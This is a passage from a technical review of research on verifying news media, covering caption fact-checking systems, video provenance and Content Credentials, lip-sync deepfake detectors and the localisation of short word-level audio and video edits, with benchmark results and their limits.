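| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| COVE given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% |

COVE did best on real misinformation, but its 58.2% accuracy is close to guessing. It caught 83% of the false captions but also rejected two thirds of the accurate ones, so a newsroom couldn't rely on its warnings. AITR had the opposite problem and missed about three quarters of the false captions.

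The last row shows that the difficulty lies in finding the correct context. Given the correct date, place and event, Llama 3 almost always reached the right verdict. That test is easier than a real one because the accurate captions in 5Pils-OOC came from the same context information, but the error analysis supports the same conclusion. Only about 1% of the mistakes that Tonglet and colleagues examined on 5Pils-OOC came from faulty reasoning despite sufficient context. Most came from wrong or missing context items. A third came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries, a problem that didn't occur with the mostly Western pictures in NewsCLIPpings.

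Part of the weakness on 5Pils-OOC came from limiting the system to the titles of the web pages its search found, without their publication dates, to keep the comparison with other systems fair. A practical version should use the dates too, since an old publication date is the simplest way to disprove a caption that says "this morning".

Working out a photograph's context also helps when the photograph returns with a new false caption, as often happens. Tonglet and colleagues gave six students new captions for 30 photographs. Three saw the context that COVE had produced for an earlier caption, and the accuracy of their majority verdicts rose from 34% to 86%. The other three saw SNIFFER's explanation of why the earlier caption was wrong, and their accuracy rose from 39% to 60%. The study is tiny, and its pictures came from NewsCLIPpings, where COVE finds the context more easily, but a gain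 of about 50 points is hard to attribute to chance.

### TRENT and posts from X

In *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) present TRENT, probably the strongest system so far that doesn't depend on retrieval shortcuts. They also built a harder test, X-POSE, from 5,704 posts with pictures on X. Community Notes volunteers had judged about half of the posts accurate and the rest misleading. The test leaves out altered and AI-generated pictures.

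One model rewrites each post as a clear claim and writes search queries. After text and reverse image searches, the software discards social media pages and outlets with poor credibility ratings, and another model copies out the relevant passages. In one example, a post claimed that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman at an Al Qaeda camp. According to the passages, the photograph was taken in 1978 and the congresswoman was born in 1982.

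TRENT is a small network that compares the text with the evidence, the picture with the evidence, and the text with the picture. For each pair, it passes both lists of numbers, along with their differences and products, to the final classifier, which can then learn which patterns mean support and which mean contradiction. In the table, the X-POSE column gives macro-F1, and the other two columns give accuracy.

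| System | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | X-POSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (six similarities only) | 90.0% | 80.5% | 53.4% |
| AITR (includes the same similarities) | 93.3% | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| TRENT | 92.5% | 79.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the same evidence | – | – | 61.3% |

On real posts, the systems that do best on the older tests lose most of their advantage over guessing. TRENT's lead over Gemini 3 Flash amounts to about ten of the 557 test posts, so it may be chance. The general-purpose models were mostly small, fast versions, and they received ready-made passages. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a larger model would do if it ran its own searches.

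Some of the errors are in the labels. One post joked that a president speaking behind bulletproof glass looked frozen in an ice cube. It is labeled misinformation because a volunteer added a corrective note, though only 7 of 192 raters found the note helpful. On the 120 test posts whose notes had at least 90% support, TRENT's score rose to 70.8%.

Web evidence raised TRENT's score by only about four points, from 59.2%. That is disappointing for tracing, its central idea, although the gain was between seven and eight points on posts with reliable labels.

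### From photographs to video

Public reverse image search works on still pictures, so tracing a video usually starts with key frames, a few frames that represent its different scenes. Another option is a fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same after compression. In a simple version, the software shrinks a frame to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Two copies of the same frame might differ in three or four of them, and unrelated frames in about half. Cropping or mirroring the video can defeat this version. *Contrastive learning for video reuse detection* (2026) notes that the largest video platforms already run their own systems, of varying quality, to find reused copyrighted material. The platforms are also best placed to trace out-of-context video because they hold the earlier uploads.

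*When Seeing Is Not Believing* provides the best test of how well AI models trace video on the open web. It has 222 manipulated videos, each with three to five false points. A model looks at sampled frames, guesses which elements are authentic, searches for related videos and compares them with the suspect one, for up to six rounds. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, identified 61% of the false points and fully explained 43% of the videos.

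The most relevant category uses splicing to place footage of a real event in a false time, place or context. GPT-5.5 found 88% of the false points in this category and fully explained 84% of the videos, but there were only about 25 videos. The originals were publicly available, mostly on YouTube, which favours tracing. An unedited clip with a false caption might be easier, since the whole clip matches its source, but the benchmark doesn't test that case.

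Searching with words worked better than searching with pictures. Google Lens, given 16 frames per video and ten results for each, found 26% of the sources. The best text search found 60% while looking at no more than six videos. Footage of identifiable incidents was easier to trace than footage of daily life or product reviews, because a search needs a distinctive detail, such as a name or an event. An anonymous street march would probably be hard to trace unless a banner or a landmark identified it.

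Three researchers with video-editing experience, who could also search, fully explained 37% of a 54-video subset, so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. False alarms were less of a problem than in COVE's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 5% of 60 authentic videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 17%.

### Missing, late and wrong evidence

The main objection to tracing is that new footage has no earlier copy. If the first upload of the march already carries the false caption, a reverse search finds either nothing or more copies with the same caption. The best remaining evidence is other coverage of the same event. *NewsRECON* (2026) infers a photograph's date and place from retrieved news articles, which could help when no copy of the photograph turns up, though it still requires that somebody reported on the event.

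Timing also makes laboratory results look better than they should. In X-POSE, half of the retrieved articles appeared after the post they helped to check, so a fact-checker working on the day of the post wouldn't have had them. When Papadopoulos and colleagues allowed only earlier articles, TRENT's score fell from 63.1% to 62.2%, and to 60.1% when they also trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. The drops are modest, but the score was already low. For 919 of the 5,704 posts, the search found no relevant passage.

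Web evidence can also be wrong. A post in X-POSE mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine" on a sign. The photograph showed the University of Ottawa, as the Community Note explained. But the search returned a partisan website that repeated the Columbia story, TRENT's filter let the site through, and TRENT judged the post accurate. Nearly half of the retrieved articles had no credibility rating.

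Stricter filters can discard useful evidence. *E-FreeM²* (Phan, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps only evidence in English from trusted outlets. If local Polish papers had been the only ones to cover the Warsaw march, this filter would discard the proof.

Tracing can make a subtle forgery look genuine. Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh (*D-SECURE*, 2026) point out that systems based on web evidence reduce a post to a rough claim and may miss a small edit, such as a swapped face. If someone changed one word in the minister's speech, a search would still find plenty of genuine coverage of the press conference, and software that checked only whether the event took place would support the post. They therefore run a separate detector for small edits on any post that the web evidence doesn't refute.

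### Content Credentials: a signed record in the file

Search would matter less if footage carried a reliable account of its own origin. Content Credentials are an attempt at this, based on a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). For a video, they work roughly like this:

1. When a camera saves a clip, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
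2. The camera puts the hash into a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. If someone cuts the clip in software that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that lists the edit and refers to the original one.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again, checks the signatures and looks up whether it should trust the signers.

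For the minister's clip, reposted a year later as "this morning", the record would give the true date without any search. For the Warsaw march, it might also give the place, if the camera had stored it. The record doesn't show whether the caption is accurate, though, and if the camera is set to the wrong date, the signed date will be wrong too. If someone films a screen with a signing camera, the record will be valid for the new recording, but it won't show where the footage on the screen came from.

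Most files have no such record, because most cameras and editing programs don't create one. Existing records are also easy to lose. When a platform transcodes a video (compresses it again in another format), the file changes and no longer matches the old hash. Many platforms drop the record altogether. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined 605 files from 19 commercial video generators. The weaknesses it describes include fragility under transcoding, gaps in coverage and doubts about who signed the records. Records from generators identify AI-made video, so even complete coverage there would not provide records for real footage.

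A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of deception. If one genuine clip in fifty had a record, treating the other forty-nine as suspicious would flag 98% of genuine footage. A forger can also delete the record before posting. Content Credentials mainly help people who want to prove that their own footage is authentic, such as a news agency that keeps its signed originals. The standard also allows software to recover a lost record by matching a watermark or fingerprint against a database, but this still requires a search and only works for footage that somebody signed.

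## Do voice and mouth still disagree when software redraws the lips?

If a search finds no original and the file has no signed record, a fact-checker has to look for evidence in the clip itself. Replacing the speech normally leaves a mismatch between voice and lips, which lip-redrawing software is meant to remove. Researchers disagree about how well it does this.

Zong and colleagues hold that speech ties sound to mouth movement too finely for software to copy, through the timing of each sound, the way neighbouring sounds blend and the speaker's own habits. Replaced speech should therefore fail to match the lips in fine detail, even when the overall timing is right. However, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Leave No Stone Unturned* that maturing redrawing software is dismantling this defence. She, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync*, because newer tools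 produce steady, closely timed lip movements with few visible flaws.

### How the tools learn to match a voice

Wav2Lip, the tool that appears in most tests, blanks out the lower half of the face in each frame and redraws it to match the new sound. During training, a second network scores how well the lips match the sound, and a low score raises Wav2Lip's loss. LatentSync, from 2024, is trained using scores from SyncNet, the network researchers use to measure lip timing, so it learns to pass the test that a simple detector would apply.

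Some generators now score higher than real recordings on SyncNet's lip-sync test. *Avatar V* (2026) reports an average SyncNet confidence of 8.97 for its generated speakers and 7.93 for genuine footage. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) explains that generators can raise such scores by exaggerating lip movements. The scores also shift with changes that a viewer would not notice. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) found that changing only the audio encoding moved them by 0.4 on average and by up to 1.2, which is about as large as the gap between Avatar V's speakers and genuine footage.

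A detector therefore needs to measure something finer than SyncNet does.

### SyncSpeech: spliced sound and redrawn lips

In October 2026 Zong and colleagues published SyncSpeech, a test built from the talking-face videos of LRS3. Some of its clips are real. Others keep the original picture but replace the soundtrack with speech from someone else or from another clip of the same speaker. In the rest, Wav2Lip also redraws the mouth to match the new speech. Software sped up or slowed down the new speech by up to 20% where its length differed from the original's.

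Their detector, C-MIND, trained on 20,000 real clips and 20,000 fakes. It works on two seconds of video:

1. The software crops each frame to the mouth and turns the sound into a spectrogram.
2. One encoder turns the sound into a list of numbers for every moment, and another does the same for the mouth. Both come from a network that had learned to recognise speakers by their voices and lip movements.
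3. For each moment t, the software combines the voice list a and the mouth list v into c(t) = [a, v, a × v, |a − v|]. The product is large where both lists have large values, and the last term is large where they differ.
4. A final stage condenses the sequence into a fixed set of statistics and classifies the clip.

Suppose the voice gives (0.9, 0.1) at some moment. A mouth reading of (0.8, 0.2) differs from it by 0.1 in each value, and a reading of (0.1, 0.9) differs by 0.8 in each.

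The test set has 320 real clips and 1,280 fakes. Half of the clips are from speakers who were absent from training. The table gives the share of each kind that people and software judged correctly. The "whole-clip version" is a variant of C-MIND that condenses voice and mouth separately before combining them.

| Clips | People | Whole-clip version | C-MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.6% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
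| Spliced sound, another speaker | 86.6% | 5.9% | 95.6% |
| Spliced sound, same speaker | 88.4% | 6.6% | 95.9% |
| Lips redrawn by Wav2Lip, another speaker | 37.2% | 83.4% | 95.0% |
| Lips redrawn by Wav2Lip, same speaker | 35.0% | 82.2% | 93.4% |
| Average | 67.8% | 54.3% | 95.8% |

The human judges were ten people aged 21 to 27 with good English. They noticed most of the splices, where the mouth plainly forms other words, but mistook nearly two thirds of the redrawn clips for real footage. Ten judges are too few for precise figures, though the drop of about 50 points in detection rate from splices to redrawn clips is far too big to come from chance.

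### The same-speaker control

Most dubs change both the words and the voice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the voice doesn't suit the face. This was a risk for C-MIND because its encoders had learned to recognise speakers. Splicing in the same person's speech removes this cue. C-MIND did equally well whether the spliced speech came from the same person or someone else, and only 1.6 points worse on redrawn clips with the speaker's own voice. It must therefore rely mainly on something other than the speaker's identity.

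If someone dubbed the minister's press conference with audio from another of her speeches, C-MIND should still detect that her lips form different words.

### Comparing before averaging

The whole-clip version failed on splices because it averaged too early. Suppose a voice alternates between loud and quiet while the mouth alternates between closed and open. The two disagree at every step, since a loud sound needs an open mouth, but on average the voice is half loud and the mouth half open, just as in a genuine clip. The mismatch only shows if the software compares each moment before summarising. When Zong and colleagues joined the two lists moment by moment, without the product and difference, average accuracy was already 92.4%. Using the whole face instead of the mouth lowered it to 56.0%, probably because head movements and expressions obscure the lip movements.

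The whole-clip version missed about 94% of the splices, so it could barely detect disagreement between voice and mouth, yet it caught more than 80% of the redrawn clips. It could only have done so by recognising Wav2Lip's mouths. C-MIND's input includes the same mouths, so its 93% to 95% on Wav2Lip may come more from traces of redrawing than from a mismatch with the voice. The splices are much cleaner evidence that C-MIND detects mismatch, because their pictures are genuine, and if the change of speed had left an obvious trace in the sound, the whole-clip version should have found it too.

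Even the splice result supports only the claim that a mismatch between voice and mouth is a useful cue. It doesn't support the separate claim that a detector can learn from real footage alone, because C-MIND learned to recognize mismatches from 20,000 labelled fakes, including splices and Wav2Lip clips like those in the test.

### An unfamiliar redrawing tool

Zong and colleagues also made 627 fakes with Video-Retalking, a 2022 tool that was not used in training. C-MIND caught 519 of them (82.8%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 320 real clips. SyncNet caught 80.2% of the fakes but also wrongly flagged 74.4% of the real clips, so it barely distinguished the two.

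Catching five fakes in six at a false alarm rate of about 1% is a good result for an unfamiliar tool, but the real clips came from the same collection as the training data, and the threshold came from similar clips. Zong and colleagues did not test compressed or noisy uploads, and they did not run the strongest detectors trained only on real footage.

### Detectors that ignore the voice

Chen and Xu (2026), in *LADDER*, tested more tools with a detector that follows the up-and-down movement of 64 points around the mouth. It uses neither sound nor pixels, so it can find traces in the movement but not a disagreement between mouth and voice.

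Chen and Xu first measured how far redrawn mouths move. Wav2Lip's moved 39% more than real ones, and those from a tool called IP-LAP moved 31% less. A detector that learns from Wav2Lip that fakes move too much will therefore rate IP-LAP's fakes as more genuine than real speech. The tools differed in how far the mouths moved, but the fakes from all five were jerkier than real footage. For each tracked point, Chen and Xu divided the variation in its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by the variation in its position. This ratio was 3% to 38% higher in the fakes, depending on the tool. LADDER adds a fixed score based on such ratios to the output of a small network trained on fakes.

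The detector reached an average AUC of 91.7% on the five tools, and 87.8% on the three that were absent from training. Heavy compression lowered these figures to 72.8% and 62.4%, because it smooths away the jerkiness that the detector relies on. Under the same compression, the AUC on IP-LAP's fakes was 50%.

On PolyGlotFake, a collection in seven languages, LADDER averaged 85.0%, ranging from 79.8% for Russian to 96.0% for Japanese. The fakes came from Wav2Lip and Video-Retalking, and the training data also contained Wav2Lip, so this mainly tests the change of language. Chen and Xu found that frame rate could act as a shortcut, because a higher rate usually meant a real video in the French clips and a fake in the Russian clips. They converted every recording to 25 frames per second to remove the clue.

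Their warning about thresholds applies to C-MIND too. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on LADDER's training data gave 15% on the first collection, 26% after heavy compression, and between 35% and 78% across the seven languages. Adjusting it with 20 real videos from the new source reduced false alarms to 3.5% or less, but made LADDER miss more fakes. After adjusting it with 50 real videos, LADDER caught 13% of the fakes from one unfamiliar tool, Diff2Lip, and 2% of those from IP-LAP, although its AUC on IP-LAP was 79%.

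The detector LipDA is trained on real and fake clips to judge whether a speaker's lip and head movements match. People's heads move slightly with the rhythm of their speech, and the lip-redrawing software Wav2Lip keeps the head movements of the original footage, so the head would still move to the old words after the lips were redrawn. On two collections not used in its training, LipDA had AUCs of 99.6% and 98.7% without the sound. Adding the sound changed these to 99.8% and 97.5%, so the voice contributed almost nothing.

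Head movement evidently helps, since accuracy on one collection fell from 97.9% to 74.8% without it. It is less clear whether LipDA detects a lost rhythm. It analyzes five frames at a time, about a fifth of a second, which is too short to show whether a nod fits a phrase. It may partly be detecting small jitters in the mouth or face. She and her colleagues report that it performs worse when the speaker keeps still, looks down or has a covered face. A minister reading from notes may both keep still and look down.

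### Newer tools, genuine and cloned voices

The best evidence that voice and mouth still disagree after software redraws the lips comes from SpeechForensics, a speech-content check by Liang et al. It was trained only on real footage, so it never learned the traces of any redrawing tool. She et al. tested it on three recent generators. It was 90.0% accurate on OmniSync, which redraws lips in existing video, and 80.8% and 83.9% accurate on Sonic and KDTalker, which animate portraits. She et al. describe a "severe performance collapse" among existing detectors, but these figures don't fit that description.

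Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) ran a harder test in *BabelFake*. They recorded 496 volunteers on webcams in five languages and redrew their lips with three tools, fitting the lips either to the genuine sound or to a cloned voice that spoke the same words. The table gives AUCs for SpeechForensics and for the version of AVH-Align trained only on real footage. The last column gives the share of fakes that human viewers took for real. The viewers took 88% of the genuine clips for real.

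| Redrawing tool | Voice | SpeechForensics | AVH-Align | Viewers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeySync | Cloned | 67.1% | 9.1% | 38% |
| KeySync | Genuine | 43.8% | 4.6% | 63% |
| LatentSync | Cloned | 82.3% | 12.6% | 27% |
| LatentSync | Genuine | 49.3% | 6.6% | 67% |
| MuseTalk | Cloned | 84.9% | 29.2% | 41% |
| MuseTalk | Genuine | 69.9% | 6.5% | 50% |

SpeechForensics still separated most fakes with cloned voices from real clips, so some disagreement remained. On fakes with a genuine voice, it did no better than guessing for two of the three lip-redrawing tools. Genuine voices also fooled viewers more often, though each of those figures rests on only 30 clips. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the cloned voice rather than the redrawn mouth. The genuine-voice clips are also the easiest case for the redrawing tools, because the rest of the face was already moving to that sound,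 which would not be true if a forger wanted new words.

AVH-Align's AUCs were far below 50%, as it rated nearly all the fakes as better matched than the real clips. The most likely reason is that webcams often record sound slightly out of step with the picture, whereas the tools fit the lips closely to the sound. Reversing the score would catch these fakes but miss every crude dub.

### Tools that make voice and face together

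Lip redrawing starts from a finished soundtrack, whereas newer generators produce sound and picture together. *OmniVChat* (2026) lists Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Wan 3.0 as examples. Most of their output is fully synthetic, but Seedance 2.0 also accepts existing video as input. *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026) generates a dubbed voice and matching lips together, and reports synchronisation close to that of real videos. LatentSync and MuseTalk produced a result for only 80% and 74% of difficult clips, typically failing because they couldn't find a face seen from the side. *JUST-DUB-IT* reports no such failures for its own method.

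Tests earlier in 2026 still found lip-sync errors in general-purpose video generators. *AVGen-Bench* (2026) measured average errors of about 2.4 frames for the fast version of Veo 3.1 and 4.5 for Sora 2. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), human raters scored Sora 2 and Veo 3 lower for synchronisation than for picture quality, and noticed speech without moving lips. Neither finding helps a detector much, because sound and picture in genuine uploads are often out of sync by as much, and a forger would discard a clip in which the lips don't move.

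Outside speech, sound and picture can match less well in real videos than in fakes. *Less is More* scored videos by the similarity of their sound and picture, and treated low similarity as suspicious. The AUC was 82.5% on FakeAVCeleb, but 40.3% on a set of generated videos that mostly show general scenes. Real videos often have music or unrelated noise, while the generators had made sound to suit the picture. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked physical events instead, such as whether a ball's bounces come closer together as it loses energy. It was right about 70% of the time on clips from Seedance 2.0 and 72% on Veo 3.1 Fast. Real footage with redrawn lips would pass such a check, because only the mouth has been changed.

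People do poorly at spotting clips from these generators too. In *DF26* (2026) by Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, viewers correctly identified 52.6% of generated clips of people speaking in public and 76.0% of the real ones. But they watched without sound, so the study doesn't show whether hearing the voices would have helped them spot the fakes.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers disagree about whether the voice still adds evidence once software has redrawn the lips. The direct test is to run the same detector on the same clips with and without sound. If it does better with sound, the gain measures the mismatch between voice and lips, provided the detector isn't picking up traces of voice cloning in the audio itself.

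Segna and colleagues came close to this test. They trained classifiers, with and without the sound, on the output of (B)RAVEn, a network pretrained to recognise speech from sound and lips. Adding the sound brought no real gain over the six kinds of redrawn clip in the table above, as it lowered the average AUC from 70.7% to 68.4% with one training set and raised it from 67.8% to 69.2% with another. The classifiers were very simple, however, and SyncSpeech showed how much the results depend on comparing voice and mouth moment by moment.

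A better test would run C-MIND and SpeechForensics on the same real clips and the same fakes, made with redrawing and joint dubbing tools not used in training. The new words should come from genuine recordings of the same speaker, to rule out a change of identity or traces of voice cloning as clues. C-MIND would also need a silent version, trained on the mouth alone. Before testing, the researchers should put the clips through a platform's compression and fix each detector's threshold. They should also report false alarms. If C-MIND beat its silent version on the unfamiliar tools, and SpeechForensics stayed well above 50%, the claim that speech is too finely tied to the mouth to fake would have strong support. If not, detectors that catch redrawn lips are finding traces of the software, and they will need new examples as the software changes.

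## How short an edit can be found?

The fakes in SyncSpeech and BabelFake have new speech or redrawn lips throughout. But a forger can reverse the minister's meaning by changing one word, which leaves only a fraction of a second of altered footage to detect. Software can find many such edits if it has trained on fakes made with the same tools. It is much less reliable with unfamiliar tools, and most of its success so far seems to come from traces of editing in the sound or the picture alone, rather than from comparing the two.

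### Averaging over a ten-second clip

When a detector averages its score over the whole clip, as SpeechForensics does, a short edit barely changes the result. Suppose someone alters 0.4 seconds of the minister's ten-second clip, and the detector gives genuine frames a suspicion score of 0.10 and altered ones 0.90. The average is only 0.13, and a genuine clip recorded with a bad microphone could easily reach 0.15.

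Huang, Au and colleagues (2026), in *AV-FABLE*, give a formula for this effect. Divide the clip into T equal pieces, L of them altered. Let δ be the amount by which an alteration raises a piece's score on average, and σ the normal spread of scores between pieces. If the pieces are independent, the average scores of fake and genuine clips differ by this many standard deviations:

z = δL / (σ√T)

If the scores also follow a bell curve, the AUC is Φ(z/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

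The minister's clip has 25 pieces of 0.4 seconds, and one is altered. If the alteration raises that piece's score by 2σ, then z = 2/√25 = 0.4 and the AUC is 61%. In a one-minute clip with the same edit, the AUC falls to 55%. A detector given the location of the altered piece would reach 92%.

Using the highest score in the clip instead of the average avoids the dilution, but it gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each genuine piece had a 2% chance of triggering one, 40% of genuine ten-second clips (1 − 0.98²⁵) would contain at least one false alarm, as would 95% of genuine one-minute clips.

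Taking the highest score still works better than averaging on AV-Deepfake1M, the main collection of videos with short edits, where clips last about six seconds on average. *AV-Deepfake1M* (2023) compares the two methods for five detectors, and taking the highest score gave an AUC 5 to 10 points higher. For Xception, an image-recognition network, the AUC was 68.7% with the highest score and 61.4% with averaging.

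Dilution can affect training labels too. If a whole video is labelled "fake", a network that learns from single frames will receive thousands of genuine frames under that label. Two small networks trained this way scored 50%, the same as guessing. With a correct label for every frame, they reached 63% and 64%.

### Building fakes one word at a time

AV-Deepfake1M grew out of an earlier collection, LAV-DF. In *Do You Really Mean That?*, Cai, Stefanov and colleagues (2022) built LAV-DF from English-language clips in VoxCeleb2, the source of the interviews in FakeAVCeleb. Their software transcribed each clip, looked for words with antonyms, and chose the swap that most changed the transcript's sentiment, as measured by a standard language tool. For example, "Vaccinations are safe" could become "Vaccinations are dangerous".

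The voice cloner SV2TTS generated the new word, the software matched its loudness to the surrounding speech, and Wav2Lip redrew the mouth for that moment. Clips shorter than ten seconds had at most one replacement, and longer clips had at most two. The altered stretches average 0.65 seconds, and 89% last less than a second.

Choosing antonyms by rule had a drawback, because a few replacement words turned up again and again. For AV-Deepfake1M, the researchers let a language model choose the changes instead:

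1. A speech recogniser transcribes a real clip.
2. ChatGPT receives the transcript with an instruction to reverse its meaning. It has to make one change for every ten seconds or part of ten seconds. For each change it returns the operation (replace, delete or insert), the old word, the new word and the position.
3. Software separates the voice from the background noise. For a replacement or insertion, a voice cloner speaks either the new word alone or the whole new sentence, from which the software cuts the word. For a deletion, only the background noise remains.
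4. The software adjusts the loudness and adds the background noise back.
5. TalkLip, a lip-redrawing program, regenerates the mouth for the altered stretch.

ChatGPT might delete "not" from the minister's "fares will not rise". This would leave a short pause where the word was, instead of closing the gap.

The collection has 286,721 real and 860,039 fake videos of 2,068 people. Some fakes change only the sound, some only the picture and some both. The voice and lips don't match during the edit if only one has changed, but if both have changed, TalkLip has fitted the lips to the new word, as in the minister's "now".

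### Measuring whether software found the edit

Researchers usually score localisation by overlap, as in the AVID test. The score is the time that the guess and the edit share, divided by the total time either covers.

| Software's guess | Shared time | Total time covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 to 4.44 | 0.4 s | 0.48 s | 83% |
| 3.9 to 4.5 | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 67% |
| 4.2 to 4.6 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 33% |
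| 2.0 to 6.0 | 0.4 s | 4.0 s | 10% |

A guess counts as correct if its overlap reaches a threshold. According to *EVAS* (2026), which describes a localisation method, the standard thresholds are 50%, 75% and 95%. The guess from 3.9 to 4.5 would pass at 50% and fail at 75%, though it would be good enough for a fact-checker. To reach 95% on an edit this short, the errors at the two ends must total less than about 0.02 seconds, or half a video frame. For a nine-second edit, they can total nearly half a second at 95%.

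Some papers use more lenient thresholds. *Mining Forgery Traces from Reconstruction Error* (2026) averages over thresholds from 10% to 70%, and even the four-second guess in the last row would count as correct at 10%. Its averages aren't comparable with scores at the standard thresholds.

Software usually returns several guesses, each with a confidence, and average precision summarises the whole list. Researchers rank the guesses from most to least confident. Each time a guess finds an edit, they note what share of the guesses so far were right. They then average those shares over all the edits, counting zero for any edit the software missed. If there are two edits and the first and third guesses are right, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83%. If the wrong guess ranked first instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 58%.

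Papers also report average recall, which is the share of edits found among a program's best guesses (the top 50, for example), averaged over several overlap thresholds. The measure doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a program can score well by marking many places. On AV-Deepfake1M, the small network Meso4 had an average recall of 39% with 50 guesses per video, but its average precision at 50% overlap was only 10%.

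Researchers who work on sound alone often use the equal error rate. The software classifies each short slice of a recording, for example 20 milliseconds, as genuine or altered. The researchers then set the threshold so that the share of genuine slices it flags equals the share of altered slices it misses. Guessing gives a rate of 50%. Even at 5%, in a ten-second clip with a 0.4-second edit, the software would flag 0.38 seconds of altered speech and 0.48 seconds of genuine speech, so more than half of the speech it flagged would be genuine.

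### From LAV-DF to the 2025 challenge

The table gives average precision at the three standard thresholds. The detectors BA-TFD+ and UMMAFormer use both sound and picture. BA-TFD+ comes from *Glitch in the Matrix* (2023), the expanded version of the LAV-DF paper.

| Detector | Collection | 50% overlap | 75% overlap | 95% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMMAFormer | LAV-DF | 98.8% | 95.5% | 37.6% |
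| UMMAFormer | AV-Deepfake1M | 51.6% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| BA-TFD+ | LAV-DF | 96.3% | 85.0% | 4.4% |
| BA-TFD+ | AV-Deepfake1M | 44.4% | 13.6% | below 0.1% |
| BA-TFD+ | AV-Deepfake1M++ | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Pindrop Labs | AV-Deepfake1M++ | 77.9% | 66.5% | 34.3% |

UMMAFormer found almost every edit in LAV-DF but lost about half its precision on AV-Deepfake1M, whose altered stretches are shorter and come from better generators. People did far worse at finding the edits. When 25 participants with experience of video manipulation marked where they thought the edit was in AV-Deepfake1M clips, their average precision at 50% overlap was 1.9%, compared with 53.7% for UMMAFormer on the same clips. Of the participants' verdicts, 69% were right on AV-Deepfake1M and 84% on LAV-DF.

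*AV-Deepfake1M++*, the 2025 successor, is a harder test. It adds two sources of real footage, and its test clips differ from the training clips in their speakers, sources and generators. The organisers also degraded the videos to imitate the effects of uploading. Some kinds of damage, such as dropped frames and stuttering sound, appear only in the test clips.

In the 2025 challenge, a competition built on this collection, the Pindrop Labs team scored 77.9%, compared with 14.0% for BA-TFD+. This is the best evidence so far that software can locate edits of well under a second in clips unlike its training data. Deciding whether a clip contained any edit at all was easier, and the best team on that task had an AUC of 97.8%.

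One way to avoid dilution is to judge each word separately, as *Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (2026) does for LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M. It pads the sound and picture of each segment to 0.64 seconds, so an altered word of 0.4 seconds fills more than 60% of the sample, compared with 4% of the minister's whole clip. Deletions may be a problem for this method because they leave no new word to judge.

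### Changing a word in a sound recording

Research on partially faked audio, in which someone has inserted, replaced or deleted a passage, has mostly developed separately from research on video. *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field. In PartialSpoof, a widely used English collection, software replaced randomly chosen stretches of speech with synthetic ones, regardless of meaning. The best equal error rate on it was 3.58%. The data for a 2023 Chinese competition also included genuine speech pasted in from other recordings. Most localisation methods look for synthetic slices, so they can find only the joins in such a passage.

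The joins in PartialSpoof come from simple cutting and pasting. Newer speech-editing models generate the replacement word with the surrounding speech as context, so that it fits the speaker's voice and rhythm. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested in *PartialEdit* whether detectors could catch these edits. They started with recordings of 108 English speakers and had GPT-4o-mini change one word in each sentence, such as "call" to "ignore" in "Please call Stella". Four editing models then produced the new speech.

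These models use a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of symbols and rebuilds the sound from them. The editing model replaces the symbols for the old word with predicted ones, and the codec turns the whole sequence back into sound, so even the unedited words have passed through the codec. Zhang and colleagues made one version of the collection with this output and another by pasting only the new word into the original recording.

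A detector trained on PartialSpoof had an equal error rate of 2.6% on PartialSpoof and 23.7% on the pasted version of PartialEdit. A detector trained on both collections had a rate of 3.0% on PartialSpoof and 2.6% on PartialEdit. Software for finding the altered word also did worse on recordings from an unfamiliar editing model. When trained on edits by Audiobox, it had an error rate of 0.1% on Audiobox edits and 16.3% on VoiceCraft edits.

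The most worrying result concerns the untouched speech. The figures are equal error rates for locating edits by the model SSR-Speech.

| Genuine speech in training | Test: untouched words are original sound | Test: untouched words have been through the codec |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 3.6% | 47.1% |
| Recordings passed through the codec | 10.7% | 5.3% |

Errors stayed below 6% when the genuine speech in training and testing matched. Software trained only on original recordings did little better than guessing once the unedited words had also passed through the codec. It had apparently learned to treat the codec's traces as signs of an edit, and those traces were now in the unedited words too. This matters because someone might run genuine speech through such a codec for an innocent reason, such as saving bandwidth. Adding such speech to the genuine training examples mostly solves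 the problem, but developers have to know which codecs to include.

In *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (November 2026), Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues sorted the PartialEdit recordings by kind of edit. They trained a localiser on edits by VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech together and tested it on each. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged slices that were altered with the share of altered slices that were flagged.

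| Edit | VoiceCraft | SSR-Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Inserted word | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| Deleted word | 96.4% | 79.2% |

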